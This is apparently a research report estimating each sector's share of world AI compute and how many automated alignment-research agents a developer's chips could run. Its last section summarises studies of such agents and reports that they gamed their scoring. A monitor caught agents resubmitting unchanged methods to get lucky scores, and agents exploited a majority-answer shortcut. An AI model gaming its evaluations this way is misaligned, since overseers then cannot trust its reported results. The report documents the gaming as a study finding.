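Gelles and colleagues asked researchers what had limited their projects, while Khandelwal and colleagues asked what hardware they could get. A researcher with four GPUs can truthfully answer that compute rarely limits their projects if they never plan one that would need 400.

In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the CSET researchers favour the explanation that academics with little compute have settled into subfields and projects that don't need much, and so worry about compute less than policymakers expect. One respondent to their survey did this deliberately: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things."

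The 2024 survey fits this account. Most respondents used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. Only 17% had trained models from scratch on large datasets, and all of those models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Most respondents would run experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware.

A survey of stated limits therefore understates the compute gap, because it leaves out projects that nobody proposed. Asking researchers what they would attempt with a thousand times as much compute would reveal more than asking what they would do with twice the budget, since doubling a budget is a small change for someone with four GPUs.

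Choice of project may not explain the whole difference. Language models became much more important in the nearly two years between the surveys, and the 2022 sample included many people in robotics and computer vision. Talent still matters, since a group without people who can run large experiments would gain little from more chips. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to everyone could widen the gap within academia, because heavy users are the most likely to seek it out.

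### What universities own

Inventories of machines don't depend on what researchers choose to work on. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, reviewed high-performance computing at more than 50 American institutions in June 2025. They included systems with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of 100 trillion operations a second, and excluded cloud credits. They estimate that capacity grew about 18% a year at universities between 2020 and 2025, 43% at the Department of Energy's national laboratories and 78% in industry. At these rates, universities' capacity would have grown 2.3-fold in five years and industry's 18-fold, so the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' would have grown about eightfold.

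It's plausible that universities fell behind, but the exact rates have little support. For the national laboratories, Shu and colleagues point to the increase from Summit's 0.20 exaflops in 2020 to El Capitan's 1.74 in 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). Over four years, that works out to:

*(1.74 ÷ 0.20)^(1/4) − 1 = 72% a year*

Spreading the same increase over six years would give 43% a year, so they may have counted from Summit's debut in 2018. They also write that speeds doubled about every 18 months, which would be 59% a year. For industry, they give no starting point and name two recent systems, with speeds in different number formats. For universities, they give no start or end figure. They attribute the slow growth to limited capital and to universities waiting three to five years to replace machines.

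The inventory's rankings are also inconsistent. It names Purdue's Gautschi, at 10.7 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), as the highest-ranked university machine, but elsewhere it lists the University of Florida's HiPerGator-AI at 17.2 petaflops. The 18% therefore only roughly indicates how slowly campus computing has grown.

Chip counts for individual campuses are more useful, and vary enormously. The table combines examples from Shu and colleagues, the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, and *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025), an inventory of nine institutions as of October 2024. The H100e figures are simple conversions from each chip's peak speed.

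| Institution | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University (planned in 2025) | 760 Hopper GPUs | about 760 |
| University of Florida, HiPerGator-AI | 1,120 A100s | about 350 |
| University of Melbourne | 408, mostly A100s | about 165 |
| University of Adelaide | 200 A100s | about 63 |
| University of Sydney | 108 V100s | about 7 |
| An American liberal arts college | 4 RTX 3090s | under 1 |

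The age of the chips matters as much as their number. Sydney had about a quarter as many GPUs as Melbourne but only 4% as much compute, because its V100s were several generations old.

Melbourne's holdings can also be converted to compute per researcher. Kitaeff and colleagues report an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users across the institutions. If Melbourne was typical, its 408 GPUs served about 1,150 people:

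*165 H100e ÷ 1,150 users = 0.14 H100e per user*

If users took turns and the chips were never idle, each person could have four A100s for about six weeks a year. An AI researcher could probably get more, since many users in other sciences need few GPUs or none.

Australia's institutional clusters are tiny compared with a frontier developer's. The inventory lists 2,241 GPUs (its table adds up to 2,219), of which 444 belong to CSIRO, the government's research agency. Even if every GPU were an H100, the nine institutions together would have had about 0.13% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The count excludes cloud computing and Australia's two national supercomputing centres, where researchers can also apply for time.

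Two American sites could be much larger than any in the table. Harvard, MIT and other universities share a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Shu and colleagues report that it hosts "tens of thousands" of GPUs, but they don't break the number down by GPU model. The University of Texas at Austin planned to open Horizon in 2026, with over 4 exaflops for AI. That would equal about 2,000 to 4,000 H100e, depending on the number format, or at most about a sixth of JUPITER, the German supercomputer.

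On some campuses, computing time is so cheap that access depends mainly on the queue and on how many chips the university owns. Florida charges research groups $1,200 for five years' use of one GPU, or about 3 cents an hour, because the university pays separately for power, cooling and staff. Groups can also borrow up to nine times what they have paid for, but jobs that use the borrowed GPUs get very low priority.

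Differences between universities may be growing. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of American computing departments with PhD programmes, in which annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26% a year earlier. The spending figures cover all computing research, and the NSF's rate covers every field it funds, so both are only indirect evidence about who can afford GPUs.

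### What published papers show about the gap with industry

Papers provide a much larger sample than surveys, but many omit the hardware used. Hao and colleagues examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, of which 4,851 had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Accepted papers that reported their hardware used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

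The team found no consistent difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs, but industry dominated the upper end when the team measured operations per second. This supports the suspicion that the similar GPU-hours in the 2022 survey hid differences in speed.

Only 16.5% of the papers state how many GPUs the authors used, and those numbers are often incomplete. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with what the first author told them. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents explained that they had run experiments that weren't included in the paper.

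*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) follows the trend for longer, covering 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. It calculates the combined peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported, but only 38.5% of papers gave both the GPU model and the number. Among papers with usable data, the median speed rose from 91 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to that of four A100s.

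That is growth of about 69% a year, much faster than the 18% that Shu and colleagues estimate for university machines. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the papers include work from industry and the university estimate covers machines used for all kinds of science. Still, the comparison suggests that academics' access to AI chips may have grown faster than campus computing as a whole. Most of the increase in the papers came from newer chips and from groups using three to eight GPUs instead of one or two. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more.

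In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most compute accounted for 84 to 90% of the total. Papers with industry authors had higher median compute and were more often in this top group. Industry's advantage remained after Chen, Bao and colleagues controlled for year, conference and topic.

The same top fifth received only 27 to 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Many influential papers clearly need little compute. But like the 2022 survey, this evidence misses the projects researchers could not afford, because those projects never became papers.

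Conference papers probably understate industry's lead, because companies have little reason to publish details of their most expensive work. Counts of notable AI models show a wider gap. According to Allen and Taufer, industry produced nearly 90% of these models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from academia.

Papers can also understate how much compute academics use, because a paper that relies on a company's API may not mention any hardware. This could affect many projects, because GPT models were the second most common choice in the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed, and almost half of those papers were about running models rather than training them.

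### Programmes that grant compute to academics

The best-known American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing and other AI tools. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. They do not report how much compute the average team received or how many teams applied, so their figures do not show how much of the demand the pilot met.

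Funding for a permanent version is modest so far. Early proposals called for $2.25 billion, but in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre that will work out how the permanent resource should run. Even if the centre could spend it all on H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, it would get only about 1,000 chips.

Many researchers might prefer funding to compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Some doubted that a government computing system would stay up to date.

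An older NSF programme, ACCESS, allocates time on research computers across the country. It approves small requests quickly and reviews large ones competitively. ACCESS has served over 2,000 institutions, but universities with the highest level of research activity accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023. Its current funding ends in 2027.

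The Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the department's largest supercomputers, mostly for scientific simulations. Shu and colleagues give the programme's success rate as 23% in one passage and about 9% in another. They also report awards of 7.4 billion node-hours (a node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer), more than 40 times what Frontier and Aurora together could provide in a year. Neither success rate is reliable, and even an accurate rate would measure the share of proposals accepted rather than the share of requested compute that researchers received.

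Companies may offer more compute than any of these public programmes. In late 2024, Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips for university laboratories and other researchers. If all were Trainium2 chips, the cluster would provide about 26,000 H100e, or roughly 75 times as much as HiPerGator-AI. First-generation chips would provide far less, and the cluster's size doesn't show how much time academics have received on it.

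Google's TPU Research Cloud is much smaller. It offers researchers who agree to publish their results free use of a shared pool of over 1,000 TPUs. Even 1,000 TPU v4s, the newest type in the pool as of mid-2025, would provide only about 140 H100e.

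## Comparing the estimates by sector

Frontier developers own about 3% of the world's AI compute but use about 38% of what is running, because most of them rent their chips or use a parent company's. The evidence supports only wide bounds on how much governments and universities own, and nobody has estimated how much they use.

The table shows owners' shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and users' shares of the roughly 16 million running at that time. A dagger (†) marks figures derived from published ones by simple arithmetic.

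| Counted by | Sector | H100e | Share | Range or bound | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Frontier developers (xAI only) | 0.55 million | 3%† | None published | End of 2025 | Data-centre capacity |
| Owner | Five hyperscalers, including their AI laboratories | 14.2 million† | 71% | 65–71%† | End of 2025 | Chip sales and analysts' customer shares |
| Owner | CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4%† | 0.81–0.87 million | End of 2025 | Company filings |
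| Owner | Chinese customers, mostly companies | 1.1 million† | Just over 5% | 7–14%† with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Chip sales, analysts' counts, smuggling reports |
| Owner | Other neoclouds and businesses outside China | No estimate | – | Under 15%† | End of 2025 | Remainder |
| Owner | Governments and universities outside China | No estimate | – | 0.4–14%† | March 2025 to July 2026 | Known machines (floor), remainder (ceiling) |
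| Owner | Non-profit groups outside China | No estimate | – | Under 14%† | End of 2025 | Remainder |
| User | Five frontier developers | 6.1 million† | 38%† | 27–55%† | End of 2025 | Power, spending, parents' fleets |
| User | Google's and Meta's other internal uses | 1.6 million† | 10%† | 4–14%† | End of 2025 | Parents' fleets, guesses at the split |
| User | Everyone else, in all sectors and countries | 8.3 million† | 52%† | 31–69%† | End of 2025 | Remainder |
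| User | Governments, universities and non-profit groups | No estimate | – | Under 69%† | End of 2025 | Remainder |

The hyperscalers' share is given as a range because Epoch AI's data give 71%, but Epoch AI has also put it at "about two-thirds" in its newsletter. Adding up the published parts gives a similar result. The five companies own around 60% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold, or 7.8 million. Google's TPUs add 3.7 million, Amazon's Trainium2 chips 0.9 million and Meta's AMD chips 0.5 million. That makes 12.9 million, or 65% of the world total, before counting Microsoft's and Oracle's AMD chips. These inputs are all rounded, so estimates that differ by a few points can still be consistent.

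The row for Google's and Meta's other internal uses comes from the medians in Epoch AI's models of the two companies' laboratories. At Google, about 0.7 million running H100e served neither DeepMind nor the cloud business. At Meta, about 0.8 million ran recommender systems and other core products. Chinese laboratories are in the "everyone else" row because Epoch AI's researchers began with the American industry, which they know better (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

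### Why a public share near 20% doesn't fit

Subtracting the shares of the hyperscalers, Chinese customers and xAI in the sales data leaves about 21% of the world total. Subtracting CoreWeave's share as well leaves 3.3 million H100e, or 16%, for all other holders and smuggled chips.

In 2025, the public sector had just under 20% of the total performance of the known machines that Pilz and colleagues listed. The same share of the world total would be almost 4 million H100e, which is more than the entire pool of 3.3 million. If all 1.1 million H100e that Chinese customers bought officially were added to the pool, governments and universities would still need to own about 90% of it to reach that share.

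The estimates differ partly because they describe different dates. The list describes March 2025, when buyers had acquired about 9 million H100e (assuming steady growth from 6.7 million in December 2024 to 12 million in June 2025). A public share of 15 to 20% would have been 1.3 to 1.8 million H100e. If public holdings kept growing 1.8-fold a year, they would have reached 2.1 to 2.8 million by December 2025, or 10 to 14% of that month's total.

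That is arithmetically possible, but it would leave less than 1 million H100e for dozens of neoclouds and every business that buys its own chips. The list is much more likely to overstate the public share.

### The ceiling and the floor

To get a ceiling for governments and universities outside China, one can subtract the lowest estimate of smuggled chips and Tesla's own chips from the 3.3 million:

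*3.3 − 0.3 − 0.12 = 2.9 million H100e, or 14% of the world total*

If smuggling was at the high end of Epoch AI's range, the ceiling falls to 1.6 million, or 8%. It also falls to about 8% if neoclouds own half of the 3.3 million. That second calculation doesn't subtract smuggled chips, because some may have passed through small cloud companies and would be subtracted twice. If the hyperscalers own only two-thirds of the world's compute, the ceiling rises to 19%.

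Calculating the other owners' compute by subtraction also magnifies errors. If Nvidia had sold 10% less compute than Epoch AI estimates, a difference of 1.3 million H100e, the estimate for the hyperscalers would fall by about 60% of that amount. The figures for xAI and CoreWeave would hardly change, because they come mainly from data-centre capacity, and the figure for official Chinese purchases is based on separate revenue data. The estimate for the other owners would therefore fall by about 0.5 million H100e, or 16%.

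Adding up public machines with well-documented chips gives a lower bound. El Capitan, Frontier, JUPITER and Fugaku together have about 77,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the world total. The upper bound is nearly 40 times as high.

The true figure is probably in the lower part of this range. Correcting the list for its better coverage of public machines gave a public share of 1.5 to 6% in March 2025. By December the world total had grown about 2.2-fold, while public holdings would have grown about 1.6-fold if they had kept their earlier growth rate. That would bring the public share down to roughly 1 to 4%, or 0.2 to 0.8 million H100e. This narrower range assumes that the list includes at least half of all public machines, which nobody has checked.

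If the government share is higher than estimated, sovereign AI projects are the most likely reason. They bought about 1.3 million H100e in 2025, and Nvidia attributes most of this business to customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If governments owned a fifth of those chips, their share of world compute would rise by about 1.3 percentage points.

The universities' share is harder to estimate because most public figures combine them with governments. They are unlikely to own even 1% of the total, since that would be 200,000 H100e, or about 570 clusters the size of the University of Florida's HiPerGator-AI, one of the larger campus systems.

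The ceiling misses some academic hardware because Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022 and exclude gaming GPUs, which many universities use for research. Neither omission matters much. Summit's 27,648 older GPUs amount to less than 2,000 H100e, and universities would need more than 800,000 RTX 3090s to raise their share by one percentage point.

### What H100e leaves out

All of these shares depend on peak 8-bit speed, which is a better guide to training than to inference. To produce each new word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it is serving only a few requests at a time, it spends much of its time waiting for that data instead of calculating, so faster arithmetic helps little unless the memory is faster too.

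The same number of H100e can come with quite different amounts of memory, depending on the chip. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's arithmetic speed but a similar amount of memory, so a given number of H100e has about 1.5 times as much memory in Trainium2s as in H100s. Epoch AI adds that memory speed and software stability also affect how useful an H100e is.

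These differences change a sector's share only if the sector owns an unusual mix of chips. Google and Amazon do, because they design their own, and so does China, where Huawei supplied roughly 710,000 of the 1.1 million H100e in official purchases.

Epoch AI warns that Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speed in practice. If they ran at only 60% of that speed (a hypothetical figure), China's official holdings would fall from 1.1 million to about 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of the world total. The uncertainty about smuggling is several times larger than this reduction.

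H100e also measures capacity, not work done. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how often rented chips are idle. If one laboratory keeps its chips busy 90% of the time and another 60%, the first does 1.5 times as much work with the same H100e. The university researchers who told Khandelwal and colleagues that they waited days for GPUs were probably using busy clusters, so comparing capacity may slightly understate how much work universities do with their chips.

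All the figures go out of date quickly. JUPITER's chips were about 0.12% of the world total at the end of 2025. If the total reaches 50 million H100e a year later, they will make up less than 0.05%. Users' shares can change even without new chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, for instance, SpaceXAI lost the use of capacity equivalent to almost half the compute it had at the end of 2025.

### When two intervals overlap

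Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a ranking is in doubt. Suppose company A owns 14% of Nvidia's chips and company B owns 10%, but nobody knows exactly how many Nvidia has sold:

| Nvidia's total sales (H100e) | Company A (14%) | Company B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.40 million | 1.00 million |
| 13 million | 1.82 million | 1.30 million |
| 16 million | 2.24 million | 1.60 million |

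A's range is 1.40 to 2.24 million and B's is 1.00 to 1.60 million, so the ranges overlap. But A has 40% more than B in every row. B could hold more than A only if its holdings were calculated from a higher sales total than A's, but the total is the same for both.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owns 1.43 to 2.38 million H100e of Nvidia chips and Google 0.96 to 1.59 million. The intervals overlap slightly, but much of their width comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total, which moves both estimates in the same direction. The ranking could still be wrong if the customer shares are wrong. Epoch AI puts Meta at about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Google at about 9%, so the two would be equal if Meta's share were two points lower and Google's two points higher.

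The interval for OpenAI's compute mostly reflects uncertainty about its electrical power, while Google DeepMind's depends heavily on how Google divides its fleet. A low value for one gives little reason to expect a low value for the other, so because their intervals overlap, either could rank higher.

Shared errors also affect the range for a whole sector. Adding up the lower and upper ends of the five developers' intervals gives a range of 4.3 to 8.8 million H100e, or the 27% to 55% of running compute shown in the table. That range would be right only if all five estimates were too low or too high together. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the range would shrink to about 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33% to 47%. The real range is probably in between, because the estimates share some inputs, such as the deployment lag, but not others. Neither calculation includes the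 uncertainty about how much compute was running worldwide.

### How independent the estimates are

Epoch AI produced nearly every number in the table, and its datasets build on one another. Even the estimate for OpenAI, which disclosed its power figures, depends partly on Epoch's sales data. Two of these datasets may therefore agree because they share an error.

The list of machines isn't much of an outside check on Epoch AI's ownership estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has four authors, three of whom gave Epoch AI as an affiliation. The fourth, Konstantin Pilz, commented on the ownership estimates, as did Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling. Their feedback probably improved the estimates, but it also makes agreement among these sources less informative.

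The analysts and news reports behind the ownership data don't always agree. Epoch AI notes that Bloomberg's estimate of Google's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 7% to 5.6% between August 2024 and January 2025, while Amazon's rose from 6% to 7.5%, which reversed their order. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips, but that many chips would have cost about $20 billion at typical prices.

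A forecast from outside Epoch AI gives some support for its world total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, estimates the supply of compute from bottlenecks in chip production. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold from March 2025 to reach 100 million H100e in December 2027, which implies about 10 million in March 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply about 9 million for the same month. At the 2.25-fold annual growth that AI 2027 predicted, the total would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 20 million. The two projects may define AI compute differently, though, so the match could be partly coincidence.

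Estimates for individual suppliers differ more. For Huawei's main chip in 2024, the Financial Times reported 200,000 units, while SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, an investment research firm, both estimated 450,000. One research firm put the price of Google's TPUv7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI uses $12,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

Company disclosures are a harder test of Epoch AI's estimates, and the results have been mixed, as the early Trainium2 and Blackwell counts showed. Nvidia's annual report offers some support for the OpenAI estimate. It mentions an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, whose cloud rentals accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI would be about 13% of all the compute Nvidia had sold. That fits the description, but a much lower number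 could too.

More detailed data exist, but companies sell them. Pilz and colleagues note that SemiAnalysis's data-centre model isn't available for public analysis, and Epoch AI says its own work is no substitute for proprietary research. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the public estimates differ from the best private ones.

### Which shares are best known

The hyperscalers' share of ownership is the most reliable figure. Estimates run from 65% to 71%, and only an error of several million H100e would put the true share below half. The tiny share that frontier developers owned at the end of 2025 is also well established, although Anthropic's TPU purchases will make that figure outdated.

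The share that frontier developers use is less certain, and the upper end of its range is about twice the lower end. China's share of ownership could be from 5% to 14%, depending on the extent of smuggling, and is harder to estimate because the performance of Huawei's chips is also uncertain.

A reasonable guess is that governments and universities together own 1 to 4% of the world's AI compute, but the firm evidence allows anything from 0.4% to 14%. The share that neoclouds and ordinary businesses own is equally unclear, because it comes from the same remainder.

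Academia's own share is even less certain, although inventories of campus clusters suggest that it is well under 1%. The share held by non-profit groups is the least certain, because no inventory or survey covers them separately. The only limit on it is the 14% ceiling, which is certainly far too high.

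## From accelerators to automated alignment research

How much automated alignment research a developer could do depends on more than its number of chips. Some chips serve customers, only part of the rest goes to alignment, and the agents share that part with their own experiments. The compute available for alignment is therefore:

*Alignment compute = C × r × a*

Here *C* is the developer's total compute in H100e, *r* is the share it uses for research, and *a* is the share of research compute that goes to alignment.

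Agents read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an agent writes *u* tokens a second and one H100e can generate *t* tokens a second, running that agent takes *u ÷ t* H100e. If its experiments take up another *e* H100e on average, the number of agents that can run at once is:

*Agents = (C × r × a) ÷ (u ÷ t + e)*

Multiplying by the hours they run gives agent-hours. The quality of the evidence varies a lot between factors:

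| Factor | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Total compute | Estimates of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100e per developer at the end of 2025 |
| *r* | Share for research | About half at OpenAI in 2025, based on reported spending |
| *a* | Share of research compute for alignment | Assumed in the example below |
| *t* | Tokens per second from one H100e | A model fitted to benchmarks of an openly available model |
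| *u* | Tokens per second from one agent | Inferred from prices and typical speeds |
| *e* | Experiment compute per agent | Details from a few studies of small models |

### The division between research and customers

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was half of its compute spending. If research also had half of OpenAI's chips at the end of the year, that would be about 900,000 H100e. This estimate assumes that research chips cost as much as those serving customers, and that the spending split for the whole year applied to the chips OpenAI had in December.

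Research probably took a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 than in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute that year, which would be about 74% of its reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. Spending on research compute rose by about 60% in 2025, but spending on compute for serving customers rose much faster.

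Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. A developer can move much of its compute between research and serving customers, but perhaps not all of it. Roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute ran Claude on other companies' cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that developers may not have enough control over how such chips are operated to use them for research.

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of these final training runs with the cost of all research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed shares in January 2026.

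| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To estimate the cost of a run, they divided the number of operations by the speed the chips achieve in practice and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price:

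*Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for most training and a lower figure for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. They use rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

All three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are too few to explain why their shares for final runs differ. Companies that follow the leaders may spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of models, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it.

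These are shares of spending. Researchers' chips often sit idle between runs or while someone fixes a bug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the cost.

### How many tokens a chip can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) has the best public figures for throughput. It models Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters that anyone can download, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index at the time.

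Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for each token. In the second, called decoding, they generate output one token at a time, rereading the stored results and the model's parameters for each one. Memory speed therefore limits decoding, while arithmetic speed limits prefill.

Epoch AI used a theoretical model to estimate that each rack could produce over 600,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It then fitted the model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed. This reduced the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or roughly 2,200 per H100e.

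Longer inputs greatly reduce throughput. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Throughput falls because the chips have much more text to process for each request, and the stored results they must reread during decoding grow from about 0.28 to 4.5 gigabytes. The lower estimates are more relevant to research agents, which often have to keep papers, code and earlier results in their input.

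Newer chips produce more tokens per H100e. The growth rates that Epoch AI published in November 2026 for agents' inference capacity and 8-bit compute imply that tokens per H100e increase about 1.8-fold in a year. Better measurements may become available, since SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test that imitates a coding agent working through many steps with a long input.

### An example with 10,000 H100e

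Suppose a developer gives alignment research 10,000 H100e, about 1% of OpenAI's estimated research compute in 2025. One GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so this equals about 3,950 GB200s, or 55 racks. Suppose also that every agent writes continuously at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

The table scales the rate of 400,000 tokens per second per rack in proportion to the world totals above. The last column assumes each agent has the equivalent of one H200 (1 H100e) for its experiments.

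| Input per request | Tokens per second, 55 racks | Agents, with no experiments | Agents, with one H200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (short chats) | 22 million | 630,000 | 9,800 |
| 25,000 tokens (high case) | 6.6 million | 190,000 | 9,500 |
| 128,000 tokens (low case) | 550,000 | 16,000 | 6,100 |

If agents run no experiments, the high case has twelve times as many agents as the low case. If each agent also needs an H200 for experiments, the high case has less than twice as many, because experiments take up most of the compute in both cases. A large improvement in inference efficiency would then add few agents unless experiments also needed less compute.

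One H200 per agent is generous for the kind of work Chen and colleagues did. For each alignment failure, their five agents produced about 150 scored methods in up to 240 agent-hours. At half an hour of training per method, the training used about 75 chip-hours, or roughly a third of an H200 per agent. Scoring the trained models would have taken additional chip time.

The assumed writing speed may also be too high. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.7's API prices. If Opus 4.8 costs the same, the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report for each agent would buy around 67,000 tokens an hour, or 19 a second. At that rate, the 55 racks could run almost twice as many agents without experiments.

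Using Kimi K2.6 to stand in for a closed frontier model could cause a larger error, because the closed model's size and design are secret. The $4 an hour also helps limit this error. At the long-contract prices of August 2025, $4 would have rented at most about 3 H100e for an hour. If Anthropic charges at least what its compute costs, an agent running on Opus 4.8 needs no more than those 3 H100e. At that rate, 10,000 H100e could run at least 3,300 such agents, or 2,500 if each agent also gets an H200.

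Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) instead estimates how many people's daily output OpenAI's inference chips could match on tasks that AI can already do. It estimates that OpenAI used 480,000 H100e for inference, 44% of its total at the time, and could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5.

The estimate depends mostly on how many tokens equal a day of human work. If people think at 380 words a minute, eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task, which implies 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

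Scaled down to 10,000 H100e, the median is about 146,000 workers, close to the table's high case before experiments. The interval runs from about 8,000 to 6 million, and the estimate sets aside no compute for experiments, so it provides little support for any particular number of researchers.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

Published studies have used far fewer agents than these calculations would allow. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a stronger model using only labels from a weaker one. The score, called the performance gap recovered (PGR), shows how close the strong model gets to what it would achieve with correct labels:

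*PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)*

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

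The results transferred unevenly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. When the team tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not found the right way to get useful judgements from the larger model, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

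Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. Their agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and power seeking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents maximised the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing just one test. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

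For all ten failures, the top method improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In automated audits for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

Twenty-eight researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' best method was also chosen from about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

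A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Wen and colleagues also found agents taking shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for instance, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let it predict labels without learning anything from the weak model.

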